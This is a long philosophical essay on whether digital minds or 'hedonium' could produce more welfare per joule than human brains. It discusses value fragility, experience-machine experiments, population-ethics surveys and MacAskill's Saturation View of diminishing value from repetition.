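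Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a utility monster, because its life would have to be millions of times as good as the best human life. He compared that gap to the one between a person and a barely conscious oyster. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that, by Parfit's own account, large numbers of people are not hard to imagine. A million happy lives can together outweigh one person as heavily as a single monster would. Our failure to imagine the monster is also only weak evidence that nobody could build one, since an oyster presumably cannot imagine a human life, and human lives exist.

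How much a monster would take from everyone else depends on whether its gains level off. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, classifies monsters by their marginal utility, the welfare they get from one more unit of resources. Suppose a human gets $a\ln(1+r)$ units of welfare from $r$ units of resources, so that each further unit adds about $a/(1+r)$, while the monster gets $m$ from every unit. If $m$ is at least $a$, maximising total welfare means giving the monster everything. If $m$ is smaller than $a$, the human comes first, but only until $a/(1+r)$ has fallen to $m$, which happens at

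$$r = \frac{a}{m} - 1.$$

With $a = 10$ and $m = 2$, the human gets 4 units, whether there are ten units to share or a billion. A monster with a limited appetite is much less threatening. Barta describes one that takes more than its share for a while but, if resources are plentiful, leaves enough to fully satisfy everyone.

### Nine routes to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2021 book chapter, lists nine ways digital minds could get more welfare from resources than humans do. They prefer to call such a mind a "super-beneficiary" because they consider "utility monster" pejorative. They had in mind resources of every kind, including money and political influence, and several of the nine ways save no energy.

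Reproduction is the first item on their list. Software can copy itself as fast as people can supply hardware, so digital minds might soon outnumber humans. Their lives might also be very short if owners keep deleting old versions to make room for new ones. All this can raise total welfare, but it clearly leaves welfare per joule and per head unchanged, so *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects to including reproduction in the list.

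Running a digital mind faster raises welfare per second and per mind. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But running faster would take more hardware, whose cost would rise roughly in proportion to speed until the mind neared the limits of the technology, and more steeply after that. On reversible hardware, where slower operations waste less energy, a slow mind would produce the most welfare per joule. Speed still matters to people with person-affecting views, who care about making existing people better off and much less about creating new ones, because an existing mind can experience more life by speeding up.

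Running a mind on less energy does raise welfare per joule. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as long in total. If the human's share is 2,400 watts, the world economy's average energy use per person, each digital mind would run on 20 watts, the same as a brain. If it is only the 100 watts the body uses, each would run on 0.8 watts. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will need fewer resources to run. The physical estimates provide some of that evidence for fully optimised chips, but not for the chips of 2023.

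Two of the routes apply to pleasure. The first, hedonic skew, means spending more time in the good part of the existing human range of feelings. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom dulls most other pleasures, but a designer could remove such limits. This raises welfare per joule as long as a delighted mind needs no more computing than a bored one. The second, hedonic range, means having pleasures more intense than any human can feel. This clearly raises welfare per head, but it raises welfare per joule only if intensity grows faster than the energy it requires. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a larger mind might contain more of a maximally intense feeling, in which case the extra pleasure would need extra hardware.

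However, boredom may be useful. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* suggests that a mind that never tires of anything might repeat one experience for ever. A hedonist can accept this, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods cannot, because that mind would have no reason to move from one good to another.

Preference-satisfaction theories hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and a designer could create minds whose preferences take few resources to satisfy. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a desire that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already satisfied, so welfare per joule could be enormous. This welfare would not require consciousness if a preference is just whatever best explains a system's goal-directed behaviour. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as a wish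 to count blades of grass, from welfare, but a designer could instead give the minds ordinary desires for love or achievement and satisfy them in virtual reality.

Making preferences stronger is more difficult, because strength has no natural unit. If a utility function $U$ describes someone's choices, then $1{,}000U$ describes them equally well, and nothing in the person's behaviour shows which is correct. Comparing the strength of two minds' preferences therefore requires an extra rule. Giving every mind equal weight mostly rules out superhumanly strong preferences, but it also gives a digital thermostat as much weight as a person, which would make the thermostat the super-beneficiary because it uses much less power.

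Objective-list theories allow for superhuman knowledge or virtue, and for what Shulman and Bostrom call "super-achievers", who never lose motivation. These mostly raise welfare per mind. Great knowledge probably takes a lot of memory and computing, so it could raise or lower welfare per joule, although copying a mind saves the energy of learning everything again.

The last route is to change the size of the mind. Suppose that a mind using $c$ joules a second has welfare proportional to $c^{\alpha}$. Welfare per joule is then proportional to $c^{\alpha - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, small minds are best. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a hundred minds each using a hundredth of the power would together have ten times the welfare of one large mind. If $\alpha$ is above 1, a few giant minds are best. Human size would be best only by coincidence, for instance if some threshold lay near it. Even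 then, the structure of the human brain probably would not be the best one. Much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, and blind people seem to be just as conscious as anyone else.

Shulman and Bostrom rightly say that having nine routes makes it more likely that at least one will work, but the routes are less independent than their number suggests. On a hedonistic theory, they all fail if computers cannot be conscious. Only some of them save energy, and the strongest candidates for raising welfare per joule are a lower cost of living, hedonic skew, preferences that take few resources to satisfy, and a better choice of size or structure.

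Experts don't expect individual super-beneficiaries to dominate soon. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports forecasts from 67 people, who were asked to assume that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. Most doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would account for much of digital minds' welfare within ten years of that date. Yet the median forecast had digital minds collectively matching the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, so they expected large numbers of fairly ordinary minds. The sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, which makes their doubts stronger evidence. But the forecasts covered only the first decade, and super-beneficiaries might take much longer to build.

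### Whether evolution has already maximised pleasure

A sceptic might argue that pleasure may already be close to its maximum. Natural selection has been refining brains for a very long time, and animals that greatly enjoyed eating and mating presumably left more descendants.

The usual reply is that pleasure evolved to steer animals towards behaviour that helps them reproduce. An animal that stayed blissful after one good meal would have no motive to find another, so fading enjoyment helps it survive and reproduce, even though it means less pleasure overall. Shulman wrote that pleasure in hedonium is "set to maximum, not allocated to solve a control problem for a reproduction machine".

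Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to intensity. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no meal or mating improves them nearly as much per second. If the strength of a feeling matches how strongly it drives behaviour, the worst pains should be more intense than the best pleasures. They infer that an engineered mind might have pleasures as intense as the worst human torments.

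This reply removes the reason for thinking that pleasure is near its maximum, but it is weaker evidence that the maximum is far away. Brains can produce extreme pain, but that does not show that they, or anything else, could produce equally extreme pleasure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* expresses doubt that maximum intensity can differ between minds, partly because it is hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. A commenter suggested making the comparison by changing a digital copy of a human brain in small steps, each of which clearly strengthens its feelings. This would at least rank the resulting minds by intensity, although the commenter was unsure whether anyone could put a number on the difference.

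Even if every mind has the same maximum welfare, a mind that stayed at that maximum would have much more welfare than the average person, because ordinary people rarely come near it. How much more depends on how widely human experience ranges.

### How widely human experience ranges

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, propose that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. They contrast this with a "constrained" view, on which the ratio is at most 10 or higher ratios are too rare to matter. Researchers often adopt the constrained view unknowingly by treating answers on a 0-to-10 scale as true quantities.

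In one survey, 97 adults recalled the most intense pleasure and pain of their lives and compared each with the second most intense. Over half said their top experiences were at least twice as intense as the second. At that rate, seven such steps would cover a range of more than 100, since $2^7 = 128$. Over 85% also described a bigger gap between first and second than their own scores on a 0-to-10 scale implied.

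The inference from these gaps to a wide range is shaky. A wider scale doesn't by itself produce larger gaps, though Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect it to. If ten experiences are drawn evenly from a scale, the highest is typically only about a tenth above the second, whether the scale runs to 10 or to a million. A ratio of 2 suggests that a few rare experiences lie far above the rest, which is the "heavy tail" in the hypothesis. Their simulations also fit a heavy-tailed distribution better than a constrained one. But people may exaggerate when they compare the high points of their lives, and 97 answers from memory cannot rule that out.

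There is also some evidence that people use 0-to-10 scales roughly linearly. In a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, which researches well-being, 56% of participants said they did. That study asked about life satisfaction, which may have a narrower range than momentary pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that both findings could be right if people use the scale evenly up to about 8 and squeeze everything more intense into the last two points.

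Estimating the possible gain requires the ratio of peak to average experience, which the survey did not measure. Two examples with invented averages show how much the ratio can vary. On a constrained scale with an average of 5 and a peak of 10, it is 2. If the peak is instead 100 times the mildest pleasure and the average is 5 times the mildest, it is 20. Pain makes the ratio even harder to estimate, because if pain nearly cancels out the pleasure in ordinary life, the average is close to zero and the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

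### Multiplying the three gains

Let $b$ be the number of brain-equivalents that a computer can run per watt, $s$ the factor by which stripping reduces the computing each mind needs, and $q$ the average welfare of a stripped mind as a multiple of ordinary experience. A joule then produces $bsq$ seconds' worth of ordinary experience. A human brain needs 20 joules to produce one second, so the gain over the brain is

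$$G = 20\,bsq.$$

The cautious case below assumes conventional chips running at their maximum efficiency, and minds that each need $10^{18}$ operations per second. Bostrom, as quoted on Goodreads, calls this a typical estimate for emulating a brain. The bold case assumes reversible computers that erase one bit per thousand operations, and uses Carlsmith's central estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second for each mind.

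| | Cautious | Bold | Bold ÷ cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, brain-equivalents per watt (from physical estimates) | 0.0047 | 350 million | 70 billion |
| $s$, saving from stripping (invented) | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $q$, welfare relative to ordinary experience (invented) | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| $G$, gain over a human brain | 2 | 700 trillion | 400 trillion |

In the cautious case, the computer produces only about twice as much welfare as a brain on the same power, or nine times as much as a whole human body. Without the invented saving from stripping, it would produce about a fifth as much as a brain. So even hardware far better than today's doesn't guarantee a large gain.

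Most of the bold case's gain comes from hardware. The factor of 70 billion in the first row is the product of 1,000 from assuming that a mind needs fewer operations and about 70 million from assuming more efficient computers. The bold figure for $b$ counts only the energy used for erasure, so it is probably much too high. Replacing it with the earlier estimate of 700 brain-equivalents on 20 watts reduces the overall gain to 70 million. The hardware factor then differs between the two cases by about 7,000 times, roughly as much as the other two factors combined.

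We can learn little about the world from the ranges of $s$ and $q$, because both ends of each are invented. Someone who thinks a millionth of a brain is enough for pleasure could multiply the bold result by another thousand. The formula also treats the factors as independent, which they may not be. If intense pleasure depends on attention or memory, removing those raises $s$ but lowers $q$, and a mind with too much removed has a $q$ of zero no matter how good the hardware is.

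## The view that one repeated optimum leaves out what people value

Hedonists think stripping a mind down to its pleasure saves matter without losing anything of value. Pluralists about value see it mostly as a loss, because they think pleasure is only one of several things worth having for their own sake, which might also include knowledge, love, achievement, novelty and contact with reality. Hedonium contains only pleasure, so a pluralist would fill a galaxy with something else.

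Some of these goods depend on things outside the mind that has them. Knowing something requires a true belief, and loving someone requires another person. A perfect copy of a brain state reproduces how love feels, but the person loved may not exist. Novelty depends on what has already happened, so an afternoon identical to an earlier one can't be new. Facts like these support the Alignment Forum's claim that complex values have no uniform optimum, although the claim also needs an assumption about how the values combine.

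In *The Saturation View*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests a test for people who see nothing wrong with repetition. They must choose between a very long life with a wide range of wonderful experiences and a life that repeats the best moment possible for them over and over. He expects many people would refuse the repetition, even if it weren't tedious. He argues that if the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, as utilitarians tend to think, anyone who refuses repetition within a life should also refuse it across the universe. A hedonist can reply that no moment in the repeated life feels worse than any other. And someone who thinks the boundaries matter can want variety in their own life without minding if a distant stranger's life resembles someone else's.

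### A mind that never gets bored

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that leaving out one value could ruin everything. He argued that unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape the future, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom, the desire not to do the same thing again and again. Such a mind would replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time, throughout all the space it could reach.

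Yudkowsky gave two more examples. One mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The other makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He wasn't sure that this second mind is possible. He claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. It adds that human boredom is selective, and that nobody wants to get bored with breathing, for example.

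Yudkowsky uses the trade-off between exploring and exploiting to argue that an intelligent mind need not tire of repetition. Trying new things is useful to a maximiser only while it might find something better. Suppose it has a million days and can find the best available experience in the first thousand. It then spends the other 999,000 days repeating that experience, and loses at most 0.1% of the possible total by searching. Seeking novelty for its own sake would only reduce its score.

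This is a good argument that boredom won't appear automatically, but it gives a hedonist no reason to want boredom. If evolution merely happened to produce it, the hedonist may ask why minds without it should be denied bliss. Yudkowsky thinks every value is contingent in this way, including those that seem universal, and that any standard for improving on human values must itself come from human brains. Whether that gives present human values any authority is a separate dispute.

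### Whether losing one value loses everything

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, who also works on AI risk, was unsure that even a slight gap between a description of the good and what is truly good would lose everything. MacAskill reports that she replied to the boredom example by saying it doesn't seem very hard to specify something better.

A rule against having the same experience twice would not be enough, because a maximiser could change the shade of an object in the background and count the result as new. Almost all the matter would still go into essentially one experience. A rule that worked would have to specify which differences matter, which is much harder to write down. But even a future that fitted a crude description, such as "whole communities of people, each living a different life", would be much better by pluralist standards than one moment repeated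 endlessly. Grace seems right that anyone who has thought of this disaster can avoid it, but her reply is weaker when the missing value is one that nobody has thought to list.

Alex Turner's *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'* argues that both sides were debating an incomplete question. Fragility measures sensitivity, so it depends on what changes and how the world then develops. A powerful maximiser will push a flawed description to its extreme, while a weaker or more cautious system may never reach the point where the flaw matters. Grace had stressed that if people can keep correcting AI systems, what matters is how quickly they do so compared with how quickly the systems gain influence. Turner sees that as a question about who will steer the future, separate from how much value a given error would lose.

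In the discussion below the review, John Wentworth offered a toy model of the cost. Let $W^*$ be the best possible world, and let $d_i$ measure how far another world $W$ departs from it in respect $i$. For small departures, if the respects are chosen so that their effects separate,

$$u(W) \approx u(W^*) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i d_i^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is large if respect $i$ matters a lot. Suppose the best world is worth 100. If $\lambda$ is 0.02 for the style of the buildings, a departure of one unit loses 0.01. If $\lambda$ is 200 for boredom, the same departure loses all 100. So value can be fragile in some respects and robust in others, and a designer needs to get only the fragile ones nearly right. Wentworth admitted that the model has many problems. It also doesn't say how many respects have a large $\lambda$, and Yudkowsky's examples establish at most a few.

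### What plural values do to efficiency

Uniform matter could be the best outcome even if people value several things. Suppose a joule can produce 10 units of value as pleasure, 5 as friendship or 3 as knowledge, and the values add up. Then the best use of every joule is pleasure. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* similarly argues that complicated values may favour a simple future, because values that don't grow with resources become negligible beside those that do. It makes an exception for values that multiply one another. In Yudkowsky's examples, values combine roughly in this way, since a future with no consciousness or no novelty scores nearly zero however well it does otherwise.

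When values need one another, there is still a most efficient arrangement, but its cost depends on the ingredients that are hardest to make cheaper. Take the 20 joules that a human brain uses each second. Suppose that 1 joule pays for pleasure and 19 pay for whatever else a pluralist wants, such as memory, reasoning and attention to other people. The split is invented, and the quality of each second stays the same throughout:

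| | Pleasure | Everything else | Total per second | Gain over a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 J | 19 J | 20 J | 1 |
| Pleasure a million times cheaper | 0.000001 J | 19 J | 19 J | 1.05 |
| Everything else also 100 times cheaper | 0.000001 J | 0.19 J | 0.19 J | 105 |
| Pleasure alone | 0.000001 J | 0 J | 0.000001 J | 20 million to a hedonist, 0 to this pluralist |

Producing pleasure with less matter hardly helps the pluralist. Nearly all the gain comes from running the rest of the mind on less matter, which better hardware might make possible.

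The same thing happens with the earlier estimate of 700 brain-equivalents on the power of one brain. Stripping each mind to a thousandth of its size and making it 100 times as happy raised a hedonist's gain to a factor of 70 million. A pluralist would keep the minds whole. If they could live twice as well as people do now, the gain would be 1,400, or 700 if the world they share takes as much computing as the minds themselves. On these assumptions, the pluralist's gain is 100,000 times smaller than the hedonist's but still very large. Someone who wants human bodies and real mountains would keep much less of that gain.

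Pluralism also makes the repeating unit bigger. A commenter under MacAskill's post considered a theory on which relationships are part of welfare and require people who differ from each other. Copying one happy person would then not be enough, but one could copy a whole community, or an improved Earth, again and again. The commenter found this far less counterintuitive than copying one person, and many pluralists might agree. Someone who objects to repetition at every scale has to value variety across the universe as a whole. MacAskill makes that idea precise in his saturation view, on which each additional near-duplicate adds less value.

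### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment is the most famous evidence that people care about more than how life feels. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives his 1989 version. A machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would stay in it for the rest of your life and forget you had entered. Everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs you outside. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and took this as a sign that they want to do things, not just feel as though they were doing them.

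The argument from people's refusal to a conclusion about what is good for them is an inference to the best explanation. If the experience machine offers a life that feels better in every way, and people still refuse it, then perhaps contact with reality is good for them in itself. That would count against hedonism and every other theory on which only mental states matter to welfare. It would also count against hedonium, which offers even less than the machine, because a user of the machine at least has varied experiences and what feels like a life story.

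But people may refuse because they distrust the machine, feel guilty about leaving their families, or have a status quo bias, meaning they simply prefer whatever they already have. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed detecting this bias by reversing the question and asking people whether they would leave if they learned they were already in a machine.

### What the experiments found

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard gave reversed versions of this kind to American undergraduates, 24 to each version. When the real life waiting outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. The prison result mostly reflects a dislike of prison. The Monaco result is more interesting, because neither pleasure nor contact with reality gives an obvious reason to stay. But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the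 Experience Machine* that status quo bias still operates in the reversed scenario, where it favours the machine.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove bias from Nozick's thought experiment. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 84% chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, for example that the machine might fail. In Weijers's most neutral scenario, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of the 77 students asked what would be best for Boris, 55% chose the machine.

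Acceptance rose by about 40 percentage points, from 16% to 55%. Weijers (2018) uses the scenarios in between to divide up this increase in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributing 16 points to removing irrelevant features of the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to balancing the status quo between the two options. Status quo bias therefore explains roughly 30% of the shift if only the last change counts, or 60% if choosing for a stranger works by weakening the same bias. But 45% of the students still chose reality for Boris when the machine offered him a far more enjoyable life.

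The apparent bias may also be a reasonable wish to keep particular people and places. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that leaving De Brigard's machine meant losing every relationship one had. Weijers later tested how much relationships matter to American adults recruited online. Of 140 who read an offer of a permanent place in a machine that was vastly more enjoyable than real life and free of illness, 42% thought they should accept. Of another 101 who also read that their families and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% thought they should accept. Weijers (2019) concludes in *There's No Place Like Home* that people matter more to us than reality does. But his participants may have been valuing real relationships, which would mean they valued something beyond experience.

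People's answers also depend on the device they are offered. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% said they would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept a pill that made them feel much better without altering what they perceived. The pill probably did better partly because people already take pills. But it also keeps its user in contact with real people and things, so the result fits the idea that many people will accept more pleasure if they don't have to give up the real world for it.

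Rowland removed the difference in pleasure by telling 81 online participants that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. A harder problem is that choosing reality meant giving up no happiness. Even someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that contact with reality matters should choose it under those conditions. The result is decent evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

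In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again explains the refusals by status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. The pattern across the studies better fits Rowland's proposal that many people think contact with reality is good for them but pleasure is better, so enough extra pleasure can outweigh it. If the two goods add up, then a million times as much pleasure per joule outweighs almost any loss of contact with reality. To resist that conclusion, a pluralist who opposes hedonium needs the values to depend on one another, and these experiments didn't test whether they do. Even the machine that Weijers offered Boris supplied surprises, struggles and occasional grief, all of which hedonium lacks.

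### Whether people prefer larger or happier populations

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in all, on how people judge whole populations. Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. They even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if doing so raised the average. When prompted to reflect, they leaned further towards the total.

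Hedonium would do well on both total and average happiness, since it would contain very many minds, all very happy. A vast number of mediocre experiences, which Trammell thought might yield the most pleasure, would do well only on total happiness. But Caviola and colleagues deliberately asked only about welfare, and noted that people probably value knowledge, beauty and complexity as well, so their results are no evidence that the public would approve of hedonium.

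People seem to think that creating a happy person improves the world. One experiment asked 157 participants to imagine a million people with neutral lives, then add one more person. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "equally good", adding someone with a life of bliss scored 5.06, adding someone neutral 4.23, and adding someone miserable 3.08. An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears found less support for larger populations. Only 46% of his participants thought that a larger population was better than one of 10 billion when the lives in both were equally excellent, although some of them were worried about overpopulation.

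Participants also wanted happy people to far outnumber suffering ones. If some people in a world constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured, participants thought on average that about 75% must be happy for the world to be better than nothing. People seem to want an even higher ratio before creating a world. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, cites another survey in which people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to make a new world.

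One of the nine experiments comes close to asking about optimised bliss. It gave 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, through 0 to +100, "the absolute best form of bliss imaginable". Very mild happiness was +1 and very mild unhappiness −1. Each participant then said what share of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be a good thing. If "extreme" means 100 and "mild" means 1, simple addition gives the break-even shares in the third column:

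| Happy people | Unhappy people | Break-even share by addition | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 50% | 72% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 99% | 82% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 1% | 62% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 50% | 65% |

When the unhappiness was mild, replacing mild happiness with the best bliss imaginable lowered the required share only from 65% to 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding up happiness and unhappiness would have lowered it from 50% to 1%. Participants may not have taken in how much better +100 is than +1. If so, surveys about worlds of extreme bliss will tend to understate how good people would think those worlds if they could grasp the numbers. Participants might instead have doubted that one person's bliss can make up for another's unhappiness. But in the experiment about love and torture,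 people gave almost the same answer when the good and bad moments fell within each life, which suggests that they weren't objecting to trade-offs between people.

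## The view that value levels off with repetition

Someone who objects to repetition itself, and not only to what hedonium leaves out, needs a theory in which the value of a life depends partly on how many similar lives exist. MacAskill published one in April 2026, the Saturation View, which came out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view, each further near-duplicate of a good life or experience adds less value, and the total value of any one kind can't exceed a fixed limit. MacAskill calls his paper a first draft, expects it to contain errors, and doesn't claim that anyone should believe the theory outright.

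### The monoculture problem

A monoculture is a future that consists almost entirely of copies of one optimal mind or experience. MacAskill compares two worlds, Variety and Homogeneity. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. The people differ widely in physical form, personality, interests and accomplishments. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but all of them are exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds it intuitive that Variety is better.

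Two principles that nearly every theory of population ethics accepts imply the opposite. According to Pareto, if the same people exist in two worlds, and everyone is at least as well off in one of them and someone is better off, then that world is better. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Take a painter, a sailor and a chemist with welfare of 8, 9 and 10:

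1. Raise the painter and the sailor to 10 without changing the kind of life either leads. By Pareto, this improves the world.
2. Compare the improved world with one that contains three copies of the chemist. Both have three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. Three copies of the chemist are therefore better than the original painter, sailor and chemist.

The argument works for any number of people. Average utilitarians and egalitarians have to accept its conclusion too, since Homogeneity has a higher average and is perfectly equal. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter asked whether several kinds of life might tie for the most welfare per unit of resources. If they did, a total utilitarian could create a mixture, but would have no reason to prefer it to copies.

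Anyone who ranks Variety higher has to give up at least one of the principles. MacAskill restricts both to comparisons in which the kinds of lives stay the same. Step 1 is still valid under this restriction because the painter remains a painter, but Step 2 fails because it replaces the painter and the sailor with chemists.

### Four arguments for valuing variety

A sceptic can explain the preference for Variety without treating variety as valuable in itself. Varied societies explore and learn more, and people who are unsure what is good should hedge by creating several different things. MacAskill accepts both points but gives four arguments that Homogeneity is still worse after allowing for them.

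Suppose the same resources could produce either a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt, or a different moment that is very slightly better. A maximiser would repeat the better moment almost endlessly and never create the other, which MacAskill feels would be a tremendous loss. A commenter on MacAskill's EA Forum post applied the same reasoning to torture. The commenter would rather see one terrible torture repeated than alternated with a slightly worse one, and so doubted that variety has value in itself. This doesn't count against the Saturation View, because on MacAskill's default version varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering, so he would make the same choice.

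The second argument starts from the preference for variety within a single life. Some utilitarians judge an outcome by imagining that they will live through every life in it, and they would presumably want those lives to differ. Paolo Lammens replied under the same post that nobody can really imagine an existence without boredom. People are told that the repeated experience stays perfect, but they expect to tire of it anyway and so count the benefit of variety twice. His objection is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost through repetition.

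MacAskill also points to goods that seem to gain value from being the first of their kind. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. Experiences may be similar. However, a copied experience feels just as good as the original to whoever has it, whereas a copied statue lacks the sculptor's achievement.

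His last argument is that valuing variety helps to solve other problems in population ethics, which requires the details of the theory.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what we would hope for on a planet that nobody from Earth will ever see or affect. He expects most readers to prefer life to bare rock, something like reefs and rainforests to microbes alone, and people with differing values to people who all agree. He admits that he has stated this vividly but not argued for it. His planets might also differ in how well their inhabitants' lives go, so they isolate the value of variety less well than MacAskill's two worlds do.

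### How the theory works

The Saturation View assigns value to "value-bearers", which may be whole lives, experiences, or other events that affect welfare, such as the satisfaction of a desire. Each value-bearer belongs to a type, defined by its qualities but not by its welfare level. An experience's type might depend on whether it is joyful or awe-inspiring, visual or tactile, simple or complex. The types form a landscape in which similar ones lie close together.

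MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each good experience sends current to the light above its own hue and to those nearby. The first experiences of a type brighten their region noticeably. Later ones add less, and the region's brightness can approach a maximum but never reach it. The total brightness of the wheel represents the value of a world.

The draft's appendix states this formally. A world is a list of value-bearers, where bearer $i$ has type $t_i$ and welfare $u_i$. The positive intensity at a point $s$ in the landscape is

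$$I^+(s) = \sum_{i:\,u_i>0} f(u_i)\,\kappa\!\left(\frac{d(t_i,s)}{R(u_i)}\right).$$

The function $f$ converts welfare into intensity, and the simplest choice is $f(u)=u$. The distance between types is $d$, and $R(u_i)$ is the bearer's reach, the distance beyond which the bearer contributes nothing. The function $\kappa$ is 1 at the bearer's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of the bearer's reach. A separate sum over the bearers with negative welfare gives the negative intensity, $I^-(s)$.

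A saturation function $\varphi$ then converts intensity into illumination. It increases from 0 towards a limit of 1 and is concave, so equal additions of intensity bring smaller and smaller gains. The value of the world is

$$V = \int_T C(s)\,\varphi(I^+(s))\,d\mu(s) - \int_T C(s)\,\varphi(I^-(s))\,d\mu(s),$$

where $T$ is the whole landscape, $\mu$ measures the size of its regions, and $C(s)$ is the most value available at $s$. MacAskill requires the integral of $C$ to be finite, so a world's value has an upper and a lower limit.

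Two more conditions define the Saturation View. Under "limited reach", even infinitely many copies of one type leave at least a fixed part of the available value unrealised. Under "low-welfare confinement", the best possible world of barely good value-bearers is worth less than the best possible world of better ones. MacAskill also favours "tiny reach", on which each bearer covers only a minute fraction of the landscape. He thinks coming close to the best possible world would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

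He illustrates the theory with a landscape of nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer types are for strongly good or bad lives, and the central one is for lives that are barely good or bad. An outer life divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, while a central life affects only its own cell. The saturation function is $\varphi(x)=x/(x+1)$.

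The example has two red lives with welfare 3 and 5, a purple life with welfare 6, and a turquoise life with welfare −4. MacAskill gives its value as 2. This follows if red and turquoise are in corners, where they reach four cells each, and purple is in the middle of an edge next to red, where it reaches six. Red's total welfare of 8 then adds 2 to each of its four cells, purple adds 1 to each of its six, and turquoise adds 1 unit of negative intensity to each of its four.

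| Cells | Number of cells | Intensity in each | Illumination in each | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by red and purple | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Reached by purple but not red | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reached by turquoise | 4 | 1 (negative) | 0.5 | −2 |

The theory counts good and bad separately, so a cell can appear in both kinds of row. In this landscape a monoculture can illuminate at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach 9.

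### Repugnant worlds and long shots

On the total view, any world of excellent lives is worse than some world with enough people whose lives are all barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. The Saturation View avoids it through low-welfare confinement. In the nine-cell example, barely good lives can illuminate only the central cell, so their total value stays below 1 however many there are.

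Lammens called this condition an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill has two defences. The first is that the landscape is only a mathematical structure for expressing considered moral judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. But if he relies on this defence, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is no extra evidence for the theory, because he designed the theory to avoid it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* similarly criticises him for fitting the mathematics to his intuitions. His second defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good versions. This is a better argument because it doesn't assume that the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

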